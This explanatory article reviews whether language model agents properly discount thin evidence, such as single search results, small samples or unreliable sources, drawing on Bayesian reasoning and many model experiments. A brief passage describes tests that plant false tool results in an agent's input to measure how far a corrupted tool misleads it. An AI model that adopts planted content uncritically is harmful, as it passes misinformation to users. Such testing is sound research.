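# Do language model agents discount thin evidence from a single tool call or search result?

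## How far one result should move a belief

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, chooses and calls tools, reads what they return and then answers or acts. A tool result is whatever a tool call returns, such as a list of search results, the output of a program, or a report from a second agent (a sub-agent) that did part of the task. Retrieval-augmented generation is a related method in which software fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers, usually without the model deciding whether to search.

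An agent often bases its answer on one tool result. Suppose a user asks whether a small hotel accepts dogs. The agent runs a search, opens one page, finds the words "dogs welcome" and tells the user yes. The answer may well be right, but how confident the agent should be depends on facts it can't learn from those two words, such as whether the owner or a guest wrote them, and how long ago. Evidence is thin when it justifies only a small change of belief, because it rests on few observations, an unreliable source or a single origin. Experiments, most of them from 2026, have tested whether agents discount thin evidence. Interpreting these experiments requires a standard for how much a given result should move a belief.

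Probability theory supplies it. The prior is the probability that the agent gives to a claim before it sees a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, most simply when one writes probabilities as odds (a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1):

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

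The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the belief should not change. If a booking site prints "dogs welcome" on every listing by default, the ratio is 1, and the agent learns nothing from the words even though they directly answer its question.

### Strength and weight

The likelihood ratio depends on both the strength and the weight of evidence, which the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished in a 1992 paper, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. Strength is how extreme or one-sided the evidence is. Weight is how much it deserves to count, given the sample size and the reliability of the source. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Tversky's 1992 report to the US Air Force office that funded the work, *Decision Under Conflict*, summarises the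 hypothesis that people focus on strength with too little regard for weight. If so, they should be overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

In the main test, students imagined spinning a coin whose slightly uneven rim makes it favour one side. They knew that it lands on the favoured side 3 times in 5, but not which side that is. They then saw twelve samples of 3 to 33 spins, all with a majority of heads, and for each sample gave the probability that the coin favours heads. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), an earlier report to the same office, contains a draft of the paper with the instructions.

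The correct answers follow from the odds formula. The two rival rates of heads are 0.6 and 0.4, so each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased towards heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, h heads and t tails give odds of 1.5 to the power (h − t), which depends only on the difference between heads and tails. Three heads in 3 spins have a difference of 3 and give odds of 3.375 to 1, a probability of 0.77. Ten heads in 17 spins have the same difference, so they justify the same probability. Few people find this obvious, because a perfect run looks like much stronger evidence than a 10–7 split.

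Taking logarithms shows where strength and weight sit:

log posterior odds = n × ((h − t) / n) × log 1.5

Here the weight is n, the number of spins, and the strength is (h − t)/n, the margin as a share of the sample. The two are multiplied, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the result unchanged. The run of three has weight 3 and strength 1, and the longer sample has weight 17 and strength 3/17.

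The students instead gave a median answer of 85% for 3 heads in 3 and 59.5% for 10 in 17. The gap was wider for two samples that both justify 88%, with medians of 92.5% for 5 heads in 5 and 64.5% for 11 in 17. Griffin and Tversky fitted a version of the equation above to the answers, with a separate coefficient for each factor. Correct reasoning gives both a coefficient of 1, but the fitted values were 0.81 for strength and 0.31 for weight.

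The size of the bias is still an open question. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, objected that the original participants only imagined the coin, and that a $20 prize for the most accurate person does not reward honest answers. They ran an experiment with real dice and 111 people at the University of Durham. One cup held ten-sided dice with six white and four blue sides, and another held dice with four white and six blue. An experimenter secretly picked a cup and rolled all the dice in it. Participants then bet on which cup it was at 19 different odds, knowing that one of their bets would count for real money. After correcting for dislike of risk, which they measured with a separate set of lotteries, the researchers could infer the probability a person had in mind from the odds at which that person switched from betting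 on one cup to the other.

| Sample | Justified probability | Median stated, 1992 | Estimated from bets, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 9 of 17 | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.55 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 10 of 17 | 0.77 | 0.595 | 0.60 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.88 | 0.925 | 0.70 |
| 11 of 17 | 0.88 | 0.645 | 0.63 |

In both experiments, the small, one-sided sample persuaded people more than a larger sample that justified the same belief, but the average gap within a pair fell from 20.6 percentage points to 6.1. In the betting data, no sample pushed people past the justified value. They moved too little on small samples and even less, relative to what was justified, on large ones. So a person can give strength too much importance compared with weight and still believe thin evidence less than they should. An experiment on agents also has to distinguish these two errors.

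Other studies of people have found errors in both directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. (By a strong signal they mean an informative one, with strength and weight already combined.) In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (reprinted 2002), Griffin and Tversky noted that overconfidence is common but disappears on very easy questions, and that people who update step by step on a stream of data tend to change their beliefs too little. So we can't safely assume that a reasoner who errs will believe too readily.

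The draft in Tversky's 1990 report describes a further experiment, in which students saw samples of 12 coin spins and judged which of two kinds of coin had produced them. In one version the coins came up heads 60% and 50% of the time, and 9 heads justified a 72% probability that the sample came from the 60% coin. In another the rates were 60% and 25%, and the same 9 heads justified 99.8%. The students' median answers were 75% and 80%. They had looked at how well the sample fitted one hypothesis and hardly considered how badly it fitted the other. An agent would make the equivalent mistake if it noticed that a page fits a claim but never considered what the page would look like if the claim were false.

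### Equal predictions from unequal evidence

The spun coin had only two possible rates. Usually the rate could be anything, as with the share of a hotel's guests who liked their stay. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After one head in one toss, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads as 2/3 rather than 1. The rule moves estimates from small samples towards one half and barely changes estimates from large ones, which is the simplest form of discounting for sample size.

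A probability alone does not show how much evidence is behind it. Starting from a uniform prior, 2 heads in 2 tosses give a probability of 3/4 = 0.75 that the next toss is heads, and 30 heads in 40 give 31/42, about 0.74. The two beliefs make nearly the same prediction, but new evidence changes them by different amounts. After 16 more tosses with 4 heads, the totals are 6 heads in 18 and 34 in 56, and the probabilities fall to 7/20 = 0.35 and 35/58, about 0.60. The belief based on only 2 tosses fell much further and now favors tails.

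Two coin flips leave nearly every rate of heads possible. After 2 heads in 2 flips, the standard deviation of the unknown rate is about 0.19, and after 30 in 40 it is about 0.07. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth, and measures it by how far fresh evidence moves the belief. For an ideal observer, this weight equals the number of observations already seen. In the nine language models tested, it depended more on the form of the evidence than on its amount.

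None of this happens with the spun coin. Only two rates are possible there, so only the difference between heads and tails matters, and 3 heads in 3 spins justifies the same belief as 10 in 17, both now and after any further spins. An unknown rate requires both counts. An agent that summarizes a page of reviews as "about three quarters of guests were happy" instead of "30 of 40" therefore loses the counts it needs to combine that page with the next.

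### Reports from a source of known reliability

Most tool results are not samples but assertions. Somebody wrote that the hotel takes dogs. What matters then is source reliability, meaning how often the source's reports are correct. Call it r, and suppose for the moment that the source is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The likelihood ratio of one report is r/(1 − r), so

posterior odds = prior odds × r / (1 − r)

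Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave language models reports with r = 0.65, a reasonable value for a mediocre web source. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. An agent that starts at a probability of 0.5 should move to 0.65 after one such report. If it starts at 0.2, perhaps because few hotels of that kind accept animals, its odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.46. That is a probability of 0.32, so it should still answer no.

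People tend to give the prior too little weight at this step. According to the 1990 draft, Griffin and Tversky told another group of students how common heads-favouring coins were before showing them the results of 10 spins. When 1 coin in 10 favoured heads, 7 heads justified a 36% probability that the coin was one of them, but the median answer was 60%. When 9 in 10 did, 5 heads justified a probability of 90%, but the median answer was again 60%. The background rate had some influence on the students' answers, but the sample had more than twice as much.

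Web sources are often more accurate when the true answer is yes than when it is no, or the reverse, and a single reliability figure hides the difference. For example, a listings site might show "dogs welcome" for 95% of the hotels that accept dogs and also for 80% of those that refuse them, since owners rarely correct the default. A yes from this site has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, about 1.19, and raises the probability that the hotel accepts dogs from 0.50 to only 0.54. A no has a ratio of 0.20/0.05 = 4 in favor of refusal and raises the probability that the hotel refuses dogs from 0.50 to 0.80.

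More reports help if they are independent, meaning that they come from separate observations. Each then multiplies the odds by its own factor. Six independent reports at r = 0.65 that all agree multiply the odds by 1.86 six times, to about 41 to 1, which raises an even prior to 0.98. If five of the six were copied from the other, they add no evidence, and the belief should be 0.65. The two cases can look identical on the screen. Shao and colleagues point out that retrieval-augmented generation, groups of agents that reach a consensus, and agents that store notes for later all combine texts that often come from one source. If the six reports share some of their errors but not all, the belief should be between 0.65 and 0.98.

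### When a single result is enough

One result can be enough to justify a fairly confident answer. In the hotel example, suppose the agent knows nothing about the hotel, so its prior is 0.5, and the page is the hotel's own, and such pages are right 95 times in 100. By the formula, that one report moves the belief to 0.95, so the agent should say yes and be fairly confident. If it held back because it had only one source, it would be wrong more often, or would waste the user's time on searches that can hardly change the answer.

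The same holds for questions with many possible answers, such as the year in which the hotel opened. Suppose there are ten candidate years, all equally likely to the agent, and a source that gives the right year with probability r and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong years at random. The prior odds for any given year are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a report that names it is r divided by (1 − r)/9, or 9r/(1 − r). Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of r to 1 − r, so the posterior probability is r again. With r = 0.65, the reported year has a probability of 0.65 and each of the others less than 0.04. An agent with no knowledge of its own should therefore adopt even a mediocre source's answer, since every other answer is less likely. It should account for the source's mediocrity by stating less confidence, or by being less willing to take actions that would do harm if the answer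 were wrong.

The calculation changes when the agent already has a belief about the answer. Suppose it is 90% sure the hotel refuses dogs, and a source reports that dogs are welcome. If the source has r = 0.65, the probability that dogs are welcome rises from 0.10 to 0.17, and the agent should keep its answer. If r = 0.95, the probability rises to 0.68, and the agent should change its answer. For a yes-or-no question, the agent should switch when the source's reliability is higher than the agent's confidence. This assumes that the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about nine times in ten when it is 90% sure. An overconfident agent that follows this rule will reject sources it should believe.

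An agent that adopts a false tool result has not necessarily weighed the evidence badly. Experimenters commonly plant a false result and count how often it turns up in the final answer. They know the result is false, but the agent has only its own knowledge, the text of the result and whatever it can infer about the tool. Suppose a search tool is right 95% of the time in ordinary use, and an experimenter swaps in a false page that looks like any other. An agent with no view of its own that gives the page a 95% chance of being right has reasoned correctly, even though its answer is wrong. The count is a good measure of how much damage a corrupted tool can do, but readers can infer little from it about the agent's judgement unless the agent had some reason to doubt the result.

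A fair test has to establish the model's prior belief. The usual way is to ask the question first without the tool, but the test should record the model's confidence as well as its answer, because a model can be right while barely 40% confident, and such a model should often defer to the tool's result. The test should also keep the wording of the result fixed while changing the sample size, the source or the number of separate origins. Otherwise, a page that persuades through fluent writing will look like one that persuades through evidence. Griffin and Tversky's paired samples instead keep the justified belief constant and change the mixture of strength and weight, so any difference in the answers is a mistake.

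The agent must also have enough information to work out how reliable the source is. Shao and colleagues give the reliability and the links between sources in the prompt, so every case has an exact right answer. But this turns the task into a probability puzzle, and real web pages don't state their value of r. Tests with realistic pages are closer to agents' usual work, but how strongly the agent should believe a claim is then a matter of judgement, and usually only the direction in which its belief should move is beyond dispute.

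The question put to the agent should also stay the same. Kvam and Pleskac, in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, found in two perceptual tasks that people gave strength and weight roughly equal credence when making a choice, but overemphasised strength elsewhere. An agent's final answer and its stated confidence could likewise differ in how they reflect strength and weight, so results for one may not hold for the other. A test also needs true results among the false ones, because an agent that ignored its tools would never adopt a planted falsehood but would be useless for looking things up.

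## Sample size and the amount of evidence behind a claim

Li and colleagues measured how many observations a model's belief is worth, using a coin with a fixed but unknown rate of heads. Their prompts gave the earlier tosses either as a record, which listed every outcome in order, or as a summary, which stated only the totals (such as 27 heads and 37 tails in 64 observations). An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence, because the order of independent tosses carries no information about the rate. The researchers then added a line reporting 16 new tosses, of which 4 or 12 were heads, and asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the percentage chance that the next toss lands heads, which should be the same number.

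### A belief measured in tosses

Suppose the old tosses contain a share π of heads and the m new tosses contain a share κ. Li and colleagues varied both shares, collected the model's final answers p (as probabilities) and fitted a straight-line equation to them:

p = c + a × π + S × κ

The coefficient a measures how much of the old belief remains in the final answer, and S measures how strongly the answer responds to the new tosses. The old belief is then worth this many tosses:

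w = m × a / S

Laplace's rule of succession shows why w equals n, the number of old tosses, for an ideal observer. After n old tosses with nπ heads and m new ones with mκ heads, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(nπ + mκ + 1) / (n + m + 2)

so a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2). Dividing a by S cancels the denominators and leaves n/m, and multiplying by m gives n. A stronger or weaker prior would change the 1 and the 2, but it would cancel in the same way. So would a habit of squeezing every probability towards one half, because it shrinks a and S by the same factor.

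With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the ideal values are a = 0.78 and S = 0.20. Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 8 to 397 billion parameters. When asked about the next toss, the three largest kept too little of the old belief (a between 0.50 and 0.65) and moved too far towards the new tosses (S between 0.32 and 0.38), as if they had seen only 21 to 32 old tosses instead of 64.

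Across both questions, the nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the evidence was a record and 9 to 151 when it was a summary. Larger models were no more accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the weight that five of these models and three commercial ones gave to 64 tosses.

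| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

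The next piece of evidence moves the model too much if the value is below 64 and too little if it is above 64. Qwen3.8-27B makes both errors, overreacting to new tosses after reading a record and underreacting after reading the totals of that record.

The stated sample size made little difference in the three smallest models, even though the larger sample contained eight times as much evidence as the smaller one. When asked about the next toss, Llama-3.1-8B gave a summary of 8 tosses the same weight as 24 new tosses, and a summary of 64 the same weight as 19. The corresponding weights were 6 and 11 for Qwen3-8B, and 8 and 13 for Gemma-3-12B. The models of around 30 billion parameters did respond to the stated sample size. The weight rose from 5 to 32 new tosses for Qwen3-32B, and from 8 to 108 for Qwen3.8-27B.

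Li and colleagues also ran a simpler test that needs no regression. They picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to the same estimate, to within two percentage points, and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own hardware, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about equally in both cases.

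Even the layout of the text changed how much weight the models gave to new tosses. The researchers put the sixteen new tosses either on a separate line or at the end of the line containing the old record, then measured the probability the model gave to heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would have S = 0.20 in both layouts. With the new tosses on a separate line, S was 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 for Qwen3-8B. With them on the same line, it was 0.00 and 0.08, respectively.

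### Writing out the counts

All of these open-weight results come from models that answered without reasoning in text first. When Li and colleagues let Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reason first, the difference between records and summaries almost vanished. In either form, 64 tosses now counted as 58 to 67 tosses, and 16 counted as 15 or 16. The reasoning text shows that in 94 to 99% of cases the model wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated one proportion from the sum.

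Counting the tosses in a record takes a lot of text, and models can miscount. After a record of 64 tosses, the three models typically wrote between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than twice as many as after a summary. They reached the proportion that the true counts give in 64 to 79% of cases after a record, compared with 94 to 99% after a summary. When Qwen3.8-27B's written count implied a different answer from the true count, the model gave the answer implied by its written count in 179 of 183 cases.

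The commercial models did better than the open-weight ones and discounted small samples by about the right amount. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 treated 16 tosses as worth about 16 and 64 as worth about 64, whether the tosses were given as a record or a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a record roughly its true weight but gave a summary of 64 tosses only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the corresponding record. The researchers had switched reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Reasoning cannot be switched off for Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned briefly on 98% of the prompts, so its accuracy may come from writing out the counts. The commercial models also answered in an ordinary chat reply, while the open-weight models in the table completed a line that began with the question. This difference also matters, because Qwen3-235B treated a record of 64 tosses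 as worth 16 next-toss observations and a summary as worth 44 in the chat format, compared with 28 and 32 in the table.

Li and colleagues propose that the open-weight models keep no running count of their evidence. They suggest that a model rereads the text in front of it for each answer, and that what it picks up determines how firmly it holds the belief. In a summary, the proportion is easy to pick up and the number of tosses is easy to miss. Some experiments on the internals of Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. When the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from the part of the network that produces the answer, the influence of those tosses on the answer fell to 0.34 of its former value and their worth fell to 0.29. The researchers also calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between long and short records, and added it to the activity after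 a record of 8 tosses. The short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a long record in the same measurement. If the model stored the amount of evidence separately from the content of the belief, one of these tests might have separated the two, but neither did.

### Other coin-flip experiments

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable verdict on small open models, concluding that they broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from bad priors. They measured the probabilities each model gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model began with a bias towards heads. In models without instruction training, adding a sentence to the prompt such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time" had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly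 60 to 80%. Example flips had much more influence. Three brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true rate, though even 100 did not bring them all the way.

One of their own measurements qualifies this conclusion. They showed the models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with 75% heads and the last 50 from one with 25%. The predictions best fit a version of Bayes' rule that multiplies all earlier counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so that nothing is forgotten when γ = 1. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 in an instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 in an instruction-trained Mistral-7B. When γ is below 1, the total count can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), however many flips the model sees. This limit is about 11 flips for the Mistral model and about one and a half for the Gemma model. Forgetting is sensible if the coin may have changed, as it had here, so the low limits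 are not clearly mistakes. This reasoning does not apply to the coin prompts of Li and colleagues, which state that the probability of heads is fixed.

The two papers also measure different outputs from the model, and this can reverse which kind of evidence has more influence. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues found that the next-outcome probability followed a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74 and a stated rate with a slope of 0.01, much as Gupta and colleagues report. But when they asked the same model for the expected number of heads, its answer followed the stated rate with a slope of 0.99 and the record with a slope of 0.02.

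*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters one coin flip per turn over a 100-turn conversation, and asked them to predict the next flip after each one. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to one half. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their predictions were often closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supported. Part of this overshoot may come from the wording of the question. A person asked to predict the next flip of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should say heads every time, so a model that puts most of its probability on "heads" could be making its best guess rather than overestimating the coin's bias. The smaller models also gave noticeably different answers when they received all the flips in a single prompt.

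### Findings from biology and medicine

Questions about coins have an exact right answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of this precision while using real findings. Its benchmark contains 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as the claim that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model reads up to sixteen results of related experiments, one at a time, and after each one states the probability that the hypothesis is true. It does not see the experiment that directly tests the hypothesis.

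The researchers then compared the size of each change in belief with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised this as a slope, which is 1 when the changes are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had the lowest, at 0.13. When a finding led it to multiply its odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, the slope of a model the researchers had trained for the task.

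Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were generally too low and, by the usual scoring rule, not significantly better than answering 50% every time. So a model can be too doubtful about a set of hypotheses overall and still overreact to each new finding. On the drug data, every model except the specially trained ones also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect across the whole genome, which cover many genes but are only indirect evidence about the gene in question.

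In the drug data, a finding appears as an effect size and a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if there were no real effect. A large effect in a few samples can have the same p-value as a small effect in many. The slopes show that models overreact to findings, but they therefore can't show whether models overreact more to small samples.

There is also evidence from medicine that models move their estimates too little. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In 4,545 real cases, they made the latest breathing measurements slightly, moderately or much worse, or better by matching amounts. For Qwen3-8B, worse measurements raised the estimated risk by 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, while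 better ones lowered it by only 12, 19 and 26. Some of this gap arises because a low estimate has little room to fall. After they allowed for that, the gap reversed slightly for the weakest changes but remained for the moderate and strong ones. The model did largely ignore repeated information, which moved the estimate by less than one point on average.

Zeng and Zhang also tested how far a model relies on an earlier estimate. They changed the previous risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% while keeping the patient's current data the same, and the new estimate rose by 26 points. They treat this as a fault because the earlier figure was invented. But an honest earlier estimate deserves considerable weight if it came from an examination whose results are missing from the current data, and little if it came from older readings of the same instruments. The models also predicted poorly to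 begin with. When comparing a patient who went on to need a ventilator with one who did not, Qwen3-8B gave the first patient the higher risk estimate only about 54% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

Two studies come closer to testing whether a model can recognise thin medical evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) compared the conclusions of 24 models with those of expert reviews that combine the studies on a treatment. The models agreed with the experts more often when the evidence was more certain and when more of the individual studies supported the experts' conclusion. Models that take weak studies at face value would be expected to show this pattern, but it could also arise because questions with uncertain evidence are harder.

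Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind short clinical claims on a four-level scale in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity did 25 to 27 percentage points better, though it relied largely on wording and did not work on other topics or grading systems. The claims were single sentences without their sources, so a model had to recall or guess how much research was behind each one. An agent that reads the trial itself has an easier task, at least if the page gives the number of patients.

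### Sample sizes stated in the text

The classic test of attention to sample size is the hospital problem, from a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Respondents are told that about 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one, and they must say which hospital has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. This happens there on about 15% of days, compared with about 7% in the large hospital. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave three chatbots a version of this problem. GPT-4 chose the small hospital, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard chose the large one.

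Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, including one on neglect of sample size, and collected 100 responses per model to each question. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. The improvement is real, but these are famous puzzles that textbooks explain at length, so a model may have learned the answers in training. The questions are also easy to recognize as probability puzzles, whereas an agent reading a product page gets no hint that probability is involved.

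Shopping experiments are closer to an agent's ordinary work, because a product listing typically shows an average rating beside the number of reviews. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), agents chose one product from a list given as structured data. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred products with higher ratings and more reviews. Raising a product's rating by 0.1 increased its chance of being chosen from 10% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4, to 26% for GPT-4.1 and to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found, in over 80,000 trials with 17 models, that agents treat customer ratings as nearly decisive. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models choosing among Amazon sellers gave the most weight to rating and price.

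Whether a 0.1 difference deserves this much influence depends on the number of reviews. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star, an average of 25 reviews has a standard error of 0.2, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 reviews, the standard error is 0.02, and the same difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that discounted for sample size would therefore respond more strongly to the rating when there are many reviews. A general preference for products with many reviews is weaker evidence of discounting, since an agent could have it because popular products seem safer.

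A cleaner test would show an agent two versions of the same drug trial report, one with 20 patients and one with 2,000, and compare its confidence in each. None of the experiments described here does this, and none tests an agent that draws a conclusion from one run of a program. Suppose a program's running time varies by about 0.05 seconds from run to run, and after an edit it takes 0.95 seconds instead of 1.00. The difference between two single runs varies by about 0.07 seconds, so the agent has learned almost nothing about its edit. If it averaged 16 runs of each version, the difference would vary by only about 0.018 seconds, and a gain of 0.05 would be good evidence. An agent can usually do these extra runs easily, but it can't add patients to someone else's drug trial.

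### From coin tosses to retrieved prose

Li and colleagues did not test retrieval, so it is unclear whether their results hold for web pages and documents. If models do reread the text each time instead of keeping a count, there is little reason to think the weakness is confined to coins. Agents often save space by replacing a long list of tool results with a short note, which is the same change as replacing a record with a summary. The experiments suggest that such a note may make the agent update too little or too much, depending on the model. Adding the sample size to the note would help only if the agent uses it in its calculation.

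On the other hand, many agents reason before they answer, and reasoning corrected the errors with coins because the correct procedure was simple addition. A page that says "18 of 24 patients improved" also gives an agent counts to add, but patients in two trials may differ in age or illness. Similarly, the guests who review a hotel are rarely a random sample of its guests. Before adding such numbers together, an agent has to judge how similar the observations are, and it can't do that from the counts alone.

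Much retrieved prose gives no counts. In the coin experiments, the closest equivalent was a line giving a source's reported probability of heads and the source's past accuracy. When asked about the next toss, eight of the open-weight models gave this report as much weight as about 4 to 54 tosses, while the three commercial models gave it as much weight as about 2 or fewer. Reasoning narrowed the range to between 3 and 9 tosses in the three models tested, but they used different rules. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report and used only the new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right, given those tosses. Qwen3.5-122B most often mixed the reported rate with the tosses in proportion to the source's past accuracy.

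How confidence is measured probably matters for prose as well. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models stated higher confidence when the evidence was more reliable, and their repeated answers were more consistent, but the probabilities they gave to individual tokens did not rise. A test of retrieval could use the same method as the coin experiments. An experimenter would give an agent a page of hotel reviews or a summary of it, then ask it to estimate the share of satisfied guests before and after adding a fixed set of new reviews. From the change in the estimate, the experimenter could calculate how many reviews the agent had treated the page as worth, and compare that with the number on the page.

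## Recognising an unreliable source and discounting it

When a page gives no counts, an agent has to go by who wrote it. The agent must judge how reliable the source is and let that judgement change its answer. An agent that fails at either step will believe a fan-fiction site as readily as an encyclopedia, so its answers alone don't show which step failed. It may need better information about sources, or it may already be able to tell the two sites apart and not use what it knows. Experiments can separate these cases by asking a model directly how reliable a source is and measuring how far the source moves its answer.

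### Claims attributed to news outlets

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a source's reliability affects a model's answer. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, contains 4,248 questions with numerical answers, drawn from trivia collections, real search queries, World Bank statistics and American opinion surveys. It also includes 132 news outlets, chosen so that more and less reliable outlets are equally common at each of three levels of popularity. The reliability scores combine several published ratings of news sites.

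In each trial, the researchers first ask the model a question on its own, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. Suppose the true figure is 40 and the model answers 30. The researchers then multiply the true figure by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim, say 80. They tell the model that a particular outlet reported this figure and ask for a new answer. If the model answers 55, its update is 25, the distance between its two answers. The researchers vary the claim and the outlet separately, so they attribute false claims to reliable outlets as often as to unreliable ones.

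Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the reliability of the outlet. It can run from −1 to 1, and it is 0 if reliability makes no difference. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the improvement that the claim offers:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

In the example, the improvement is 10 − 40 = −30, so the model should hardly move. If the claim had been 40, the improvement would have been 10. The researchers surveyed 299 American chatbot users, and most agreed that a model should move more for reliable sources and for claims that bring it closer to the truth.

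In about 670,000 trials with 13 models, source discernment ranged from 0.019 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Popularity had more influence than reliability, but both overall correlations were small, at 0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability.

Part of this comes from the measure itself. An update on a question about a population can run into millions, while an update on a percentage is a few points, so even a model that discounted every outlet perfectly would score well below 1. A companion measure avoids this problem by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier but different outlets, and counting how often the more reliable outlet produced the larger update. Chance is 0.50, and every model scored 0.51 or 0.52. Ties count as half, which pulls scores toward 0.50, and they must be common, because the models kept their first answer in 48% of trials.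 But even if half of all pairs were ties, a score of 0.52 would mean that the more reliable outlet produced the larger update in only 54% of the rest.

How much the outlets should differ is also debatable. A tabloid with poor political coverage may still copy a World Bank figure correctly. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the claim, but say that nobody has credibility scores by topic on the scale they would need. That dependence might justify a weak response to reliability, but it hardly explains why popularity had more influence.

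Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. A model can score below zero simply by accepting every claim it is given, because if its first answer is correct, the claims furthest from the truth change its answer the most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 47% of the cases where a false claim contradicted it, and GPT-5 did so in 8%.

Larger and newer models generally had better truth discernment, but not better source discernment. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22 while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Newer models seem to resist false claims by comparing them with their own knowledge, and to pay no more attention to who made them. That is little help on questions a model can't answer by itself, which are the ones an agent most needs to look up. Models also updated in the right direction more often on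 sets of questions where their first answers were more accurate.

### Misjudging an outlet or ignoring the judgement

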